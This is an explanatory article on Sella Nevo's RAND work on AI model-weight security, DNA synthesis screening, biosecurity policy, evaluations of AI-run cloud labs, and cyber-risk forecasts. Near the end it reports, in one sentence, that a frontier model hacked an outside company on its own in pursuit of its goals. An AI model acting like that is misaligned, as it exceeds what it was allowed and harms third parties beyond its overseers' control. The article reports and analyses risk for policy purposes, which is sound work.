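Some experts in the study objected to the burden of its recommendations. One group insisted that companies reduce the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while another considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Nevo and colleagues replied that safer interfaces would ease much of the conflict between security and productivity. That is reasonable, but it depends on companies building interfaces that researchers can work with.

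A more basic objection is that even very expensive security might not stop a state. 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) reprints an exchange on this point from before the RAND report. The host, Rob Wiblin, said he agreed with the case for better security but played devil's advocate. He suggested that an enormous effort might raise the cost of stealing a model to a billion dollars, which would still be "peanuts" to a country such as China, and that the extra security might then only create false comfort.

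Holden Karnofsky, whom the RAND team later thanked for helping with its report, replied that attackers often fail at difficult operations. Even a delay of a few months could matter if the developer had a better model by then. An attacker is also more likely to be caught and punished when the theft is harder. This is a good argument for making theft harder, but it doesn't show how much security is worth paying for.

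A thief gains little by stealing a guarded model if an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can do the same things. Nevo and colleagues saw no value in securing copies of a model that is already public, and they listed the availability of similar capabilities elsewhere among the things to consider when choosing a security level. They thought developers should decide whether to release a model by asking whether its risks justify controlling access. Their advice therefore matters most for models with dangerous abilities that no open model yet has.

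### Follow-ups and use by AI companies

*A Playbook for Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 research brief by Nevo and colleagues, summarized the attack methods and the five levels. In a larger follow-up in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same approach to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. This was one of the subjects Nevo had set aside in 2024.

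Twenty experts contributed to the new study, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. The team identified 44 attack routes, six of them specific to insights. An insight can be harder to protect than a file of weights, because an employee can give it away in a short conversation. It can also be more valuable, since a thief with enough computing power can use it to build several generations of models. The team mainly recommended dividing information so that few people know the whole of any important technique. At the highest levels, this could mean restricting researchers' travel and communication.

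RAND has also done further work on SL5. Nevo said in July 2026 that RAND had given the US government and frontier labs recommendations for data centers that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. He said this advice had enabled people to make critical AI systems "more secure than they've ever been," but he named no data center that had followed it. MATS's *Gabriel Kulp*, an undated profile of a RAND fellow, describes related work on building and testing prototypes of secure computing infrastructure.

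In its introduction to the same interview, RAND wrote that Nevo's work on model weights "set a standard for security now used in many frontier AI labs," but did not name the labs or explain how they use it. In the 2024 report, however, the security levels were "not meant to be used as a standard" and were only suggestions that companies could adapt.

The five security levels plausibly had some influence on AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023 that tied security to a model's risks, but Nevo and colleagues found that such frameworks still lacked concrete plans for security measures. The levels offered a way to plan those measures, and 14 of the people who helped shape them worked at frontier AI companies.

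It is harder to show that the report changed what companies do. Many organizations used the measures at the lower levels before it came out. OpenAI, for instance, said in October 2023 that it did not share the weights of its unreleased models with anyone except Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. In the same month as RAND's claim, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" practices like those at the lower levels.

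A company's safety framework that cited the RAND levels would be good evidence that the company had adopted the vocabulary, but showing that it had reached a given level would take more evidence, ideally from an outside break-in test of the kind Nevo recommended.

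## Biological and AI risk: policy analysis, model tests and forecasts

Researchers can't stage a pandemic to test defenses the way a company can hire people to attack its own network, so Nevo's biosecurity papers at RAND rely on simulations, policy analysis and structured argument. Two papers from 2024 deal with the sale of synthetic DNA to laboratories. Nearly all of it goes to useful research, but a few sequences could help someone build a dangerous pathogen.

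### Checking who orders synthetic DNA

Nevo wrote *Supporting Follow-Up Screening for Flagged Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* with Tessa Alexanian, now at IBBIS, a Geneva nonprofit that helps DNA suppliers check their orders. The Council on Strategic Risks published it in May 2024. (Nucleic acids are DNA and RNA.)

*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Rose, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) describes where follow-up screening fits into the ordering process. The supplier checks the customer's identity when the customer opens an account, then checks each order for sequences of concern. Vaccine researchers also need such sequences, so when an order contains one, someone at the supplier has to find out whether the customer has a good reason for ordering it.

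Checking the customer behind a flagged order costs £73, compared with £0.53 for checking the sequence, according to figures cited by Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*. A supplier that skips the customer check can therefore undercut one that does it properly.

Customer screening is also hard to do well. Customers asked to explain their order often write only "research purposes", according to Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026) in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*. Researchers at well-established universities in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses, which look suspicious. Some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process that a supplier could ask about. When a reseller places the order, the supplier may not know who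 will use the DNA.

Carter and colleagues found that four sets of guidance from 2024 agreed on the main steps, including stricter checks for flagged orders, but did not specify how much evidence is enough. They proposed starting with a minimum that every responsible supplier could accept, such as following up with anyone who tries to stay anonymous or wants delivery to a home address.

AI may make the checks cheaper. Acelas and colleagues gave five language models and two human experts the profiles of 41 researchers, each paired with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. The best model was right about whether to raise a flag 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the experts. Screening cost $1.18 per customer with the model, including a human's final decision, and $14.04 without the model. The profiles came from real researchers, some of them at sanctioned institutions, so the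 test does not show whether either method would catch an impostor with a careful cover story. The lead author also knew the source of each answer when grading the flags.

Nevo's second paper on the subject was a July 2024 RAND report, *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Epstein, Webster et al., 2024), which recommended comprehensive screening policies. The other co-authors were Derek Roberts, Forrest Crawford and Joseph Fair.

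Policy has moved slowly since then. The Biden administration's 2024 framework made federal research funding conditional on buying from suppliers that screen (*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, 2026). An executive order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. Acelas and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no jurisdiction explicitly required suppliers to screen their customers. A month earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI had joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter that asked for a legal requirement (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

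Three more papers on RAND's list of Nevo's publications, all from 2025, examine where else rules could prevent harm. One sets out policy options for preventing the creation of mirror organisms. Another examines the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires American researchers to get a license before acquiring certain pathogens, for gaps. Carter and colleagues note that it is not always clear how such programs apply to pieces of DNA, as opposed to whole organisms.

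The third paper is about the biological data used to train AI design tools. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, Steph Guerra, who led a later RAND report on AI and biological weapons, said that open data and tools worry her more than those that drug companies already keep private. She proposed tiers of access, with the most easily misused datasets open only to legitimate scientists. Such restrictions could slow research, and someone would have to decide who counts as legitimate. DNA suppliers face the same problem when an order is flagged.

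### Finding a pathogen nobody is looking for

Screening orders does not prevent natural outbreaks. Most disease surveillance tests for particular known pathogens, so it can miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material in a sample without the need to choose target pathogens in advance. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost and performance of three ways to use this sequencing. RAND first published the work in 2025. Nevo's other co-authors were Cassidy Nelson, Javier Rojas Aguilera, Nathan Duarte and Henry Willis.

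The first strategy starts sequencing when people have symptoms, and the second when wearable sensors detect physical changes. The third samples the environment continuously and takes more samples when outside reports suggest an outbreak. The team simulated all three in a setting meant to resemble a deployed military population, starting with a pathogen that behaved like the original COVID-19 virus. They took costs and sensor performance from published sources.

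Environmental sampling detected the outbreak fastest, followed by the wearables. Their lead over symptom-based detection shrank when the disease spread very easily, when few infections were asymptomatic, or when infections developed quickly. Environmental sampling gains the most time when a disease spreads before anyone looks ill.

The ranking is uncertain because nobody knows how well the sequencing would perform in the field, and a real system would probably combine the strategies instead of choosing one. Demarsh and colleagues therefore recommended a small deployment to measure actual costs and performance. A deployed force also differs from a city in relevant ways, since a commander can issue sensors to everyone and knows where they sleep.

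### Does biology favor the attacker?

Casey Aveggio, A. J. Patel, Nevo and Kyle Webster concluded in *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025) that biology currently favors attackers. Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), a blog post about the paper, summarizes the five differences they identified.

Four of these help the attacker. A pathogen can spread faster than anyone can develop and distribute a vaccine. An attack costs much less than a permanent defense. The attacker chooses one pathogen, place and time, while defenders have to prepare for every possibility. An attacker can also keep trying after repeated failures, while a single failure by the defenders could be catastrophic. Defenders have better access to money, laboratories and expertise, partly because they can work in the open, but this advantage may shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper.

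Counting four advantages for the attacker and one for the defender doesn't measure how much each matters, though. If hardly anyone who wants to cause a pandemic has the skill to do it, the attacker's advantages seldom matter. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, an essay skeptical of such arguments, makes a historical version of this objection. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold and biology has changed in dozens of other big ways, yet biological attacks have not become noticeably more frequent or damaging.

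This is good evidence that cheaper technology does not automatically lead to attacks. It is weaker evidence about rare catastrophes, because a few decades without one would be unsurprising even if we expected one every century.

At an event held by Brookings, a Washington think tank, on 30 April 2025, Nevo acknowledged that there had never been a successful large-scale biological attack. He thought one reason was that few people have the necessary skills and terrorist groups struggle to recruit them. His biggest worry about AI in biology was that it would give those skills to many more people. If he is right about the cause, the fall in sequencing costs is weak evidence about the risk from AI, because cheap sequencing did not replace experts.

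### The Brookings panel

Gerald Epstein, Nevo's co-author on the 2024 DNA report, moderated the Brookings panel. The other panelists were Hayley Severance of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, and Rocco Casagrande of Deloitte, a former UN weapons inspector in Iraq. Epstein said he could not get the panelists to disagree.

They had different priorities. Casagrande wanted research on laboratory accidents. He said the United States had spent much less than a million dollars on biosafety experiments over 20 years, and that such work could be done cheaply in almost any country. Severance wanted local leaders to make more of the decisions in a pandemic, having seen schools stay closed longer than the risk in their communities justified. She also wanted the United States to work with China on safety standards, even though the two countries compete.

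Nevo argued that, whatever started COVID-19, governments should guard against both natural outbreaks and laboratory leaks because both are plausible. He complained that governments were already dismantling what they had built during the pandemic. He put the harm from COVID-19 at more than $60 trillion and said that spending $90 billion a year on prevention would probably be worthwhile, even if such pandemics came only once every century or two.

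A rough calculation supports him if the spending prevents enough harm. Sixty trillion dollars spread over 200 years is $300 billion a year, so spending $90 billion a year would need to prevent at least 30% of the expected harm to pay for itself. If such pandemics came once a century, it would need to prevent at least 15%. Nobody knows whether it would achieve either.

Nevo's most useful argument was that controls could work at the small number of companies that sell DNA to laboratories. He borrowed a thought experiment from Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist of the Cold War: if anyone could build a doomsday machine for $10, somebody eventually would, but if it cost millions, few organizations could build one and governments could watch them. Nevo pointed out that the use of a technology can spread without everyone being able to reproduce it at home. Fewer laboratories now make their own DNA because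 buying it is so cheap and easy.

Severance suggested another point of control, private research funders, who are not subject to the conditions on federal grants. Casagrande noted that many of the new service companies came from parts of biotechnology unrelated to pathogens and sometimes did not know which laws already applied to them.

On AI, Nevo cited a week-old test of practical virology knowledge. According to IFP, another Washington think tank, 57 virologists wrote its 322 multiple-choice questions. Nevo said that the latest models did far better than the experts, even when the experts answered questions only in their own specialties. He added that such tests differ from reality and that many practical barriers might remain, but he saw fewer and fewer reasons to be confident about those barriers.

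He wanted developers to test models before release and to control access to the risky ones, and he regretted that most AI models for biology were open to anyone. He also wanted to use AI for defense, to screen DNA orders and look for new pathogens in wastewater. Casagrande worried that careful AI companies would lose out to careless ones and suggested that the US government buy only from companies that could show their models were relatively safe.

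The panel ended by discussing how to talk about weaknesses without helping attackers, a problem that affects Nevo's own work. Nevo said that computer security researchers usually tell the defenders first, wait for a fix, and only then publish. Biological weaknesses take longer to fix, but he thought the same principle applied. Casagrande thought it was often too late to start worrying at publication, because by then the scientists had done the experiment and talked about it at conferences.

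Later that year, Nevo's center turned this concern into a procedure. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) asks researchers to assess the danger of their findings before a project starts, by its midpoint, and at the end. They score the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales. Depending on the result, a team may publish freely, leave out methods or data, or in rare cases stop the project. The framework relies heavily on researchers judging their own work, a weakness it tries to address with an independent review body.

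### Canary and what AI models can do in a laboratory

In an earlier report, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), RAND concluded that the language models it tested did not increase the risk of a biological attack, but that this could change as the technology developed. Experts had played malicious groups planning an attack. Some teams had internet access, and others also had a language model. The models produced some troubling material, but it was often much like what was already online.

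That was a reasonable finding about the chatbots of the time, but the study compared written plans and did not test whether a model could help with the laboratory work.

In July 2026 Nevo told RAND that when the AI evaluations began three years earlier, models "couldn't really do much". He said they could now work with cloud labs, automated laboratories that customers control remotely, to design and make "a variety of potentially concerning products" without any human involvement. RAND's evaluations, he said, showed models getting closer to being able to make pathogens on their own. Fifteen months before, at Brookings, he had said that cloud labs still had some way to go before they could handle the whole process.

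Nevo was answering a question about Canary, which CAST runs with METR. RAND describes Canary's work as risk evaluation and biosecurity research but gives no test designs or results. Nevo did not name a study behind the laboratory claim, or say which models the researchers tested, how often they succeeded, what they made, or how much of the procedure people had prepared beforehand. "Potentially concerning" could mean anything from a harmless stand-in to something dangerous in itself.

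The silence may be justified, since the center's disclosure framework recommends withholding methods and data when publication could help an attacker, but it means outsiders have to rely on RAND's word. The claim deserves some weight because Nevo directs the center that runs the tests, though less than a published experiment with the dangerous details removed.

Nevo said Canary had shown that tests using AI agents, which carry out a series of actions instead of only answering questions, can reveal abilities that earlier tests missed. If so, repeating the 2024 exercise with current models would still understate their risk. He also said the work had helped governments and companies learn how to evaluate open-source models, which matter because nobody can withdraw them after release.

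An attacker with a model that could run a laboratory perfectly would still need a laboratory willing to take the job. The 2024 US framework explicitly included cloud labs among the businesses that should screen orders, as Carter and colleagues note. Such controls matter more as models improve, because if a model can supply the skill, the companies that sell DNA and laboratory time become one of the main remaining barriers.

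In August 2026, Guerra gave Axios an assessment calmer in tone than Nevo's, saying that AI was advancing very fast in biology but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". The two statements are compatible, since Nevo said only that models were getting closer to making pathogens. Her report recommended nine safeguards and treated outbreak preparation as a deterrent, on the view that an attack is less tempting if it is likely to fail.

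### The forecasts of July 2026

Nevo told RAND in the same interview that cyberattacks were the most imminent risk, though not the worst case. He expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the near term, because defenders would need time to catch up. He also thought that models able to break into an entire business network by themselves, even for an unskilled user, might spread within a year. Once criminals had such models, he said, they could cause cyber harm on an unprecedented scale. He noted that a frontier model had hacked an outside company on its own that same week in pursuit of its goals.

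Some theory supports the idea of a temporary advantage for attackers. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* uses simple mathematical models of conflict, including cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In these models, extra investment helps the attacker when both sides invest little and the defender when both invest a lot. One explanation is that early searches find flaws attackers can use, while a thorough enough search lets defenders find and fix most of them. The theory does not establish how long the attackers' advantage lasts or whether the world is in that stage now.

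Nevo's most specific forecast has not yet been settled. He said only that, by July 2027, widely available models could take over a company's whole network for someone with no skill. That goes further than the July hack, which, as he described it, involved a frontier model acting on its own. The best evidence would be an investigation of a real break-in that established how much the human operator knew and did.
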